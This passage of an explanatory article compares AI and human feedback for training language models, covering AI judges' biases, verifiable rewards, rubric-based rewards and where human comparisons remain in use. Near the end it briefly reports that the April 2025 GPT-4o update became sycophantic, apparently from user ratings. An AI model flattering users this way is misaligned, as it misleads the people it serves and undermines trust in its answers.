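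The task was also easier to define. The researchers had split it into two questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrays them negatively. People had agreed very little when asked one general question, and GPT-5.2's labels also moved closer to human labels after the split. There is no such definition for choosing between two helpful answers. The project still relied on human judgements to decide which classifier was right, so it shows that AI labels can replace human labels in training but not in evaluating the classifiers.

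### The biases of AI judges

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisier but less biased than AI comparisons. People share biases too, but a single AI judge is an extreme case because it applies the same biases to millions of comparisons.

Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to prefer longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. They had both GPT-4 and people compare summaries from DPO and PPO. When they asked GPT-4 only which summary covered the important points better, it chose DPO's 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, it chose DPO's 54% of the time, making DPO the winner instead of PPO. People chose DPO's 58% of the time.

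Other biases depend on a text's subject or author. Every AI judge that Hakimi and colleagues tried labelled far too many comments about border control as hostile. Classifiers trained on AI labels were more often confident when they were wrong, so a company that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators would miss more of their errors. Lambert cites research showing that language models tend to rate their own responses above those of other models. A developer that uses a model to judge its successors could therefore reinforce that model's style without noticing.

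Lee and colleagues warned that such biases could do serious harm in medicine, law and employment, and recommended that trained experts set the standard in those fields. That may also be difficult, since the three psychiatrists could not agree on what makes a good response.

### Where human judgement remains

By 2026, AI had replaced people much more at some stages of training than at others. It had largely taken over writing demonstrations, which were used in the first stage of InstructGPT's training. According to Lambert, strong models now write better examples than most people can produce in quantity, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

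For some tasks, developers no longer need anyone to compare responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Developers can also create comparisons automatically. For example, if a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", a model can write one poem with that instruction and another without it, and the first counts as the better response.

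Rubrics extend this approach to tasks without a single right answer. A request for five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibition might come with a rubric: the response must name exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and should explain what is mysterious about them. A language model checks the response against these criteria, and the result becomes the reward. Rubrics resemble the rules used by Mu and colleagues, but each prompt has its own rubric, which a model usually writes.

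Developers still use human comparisons for general preferences. Academic experiments often get similar results from AI feedback, but Lambert reports that leading companies still regard their human comparisons as an important competitive advantage. These companies rarely publish the details, so outsiders cannot check whether the comparisons are worth their price. The chip company NVIDIA, whose Nemotron project is more open, has trained its models on a mixture of human comparisons bought from Scale AI and feedback from language models.

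Users also provide human judgement, at almost no cost, when they rate responses in a product. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed the risk of relying on these ratings, which OpenAI believed had helped make the model sycophantic.

People also write many of the prompts used in training, work on problems at the limit of what models can do, and supply the questions and correct answers for evaluations. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human feedback later. One possible reason to add it is that human comparisons give a developer finer control over how a finished product behaves, though nobody has yet tested this properly.
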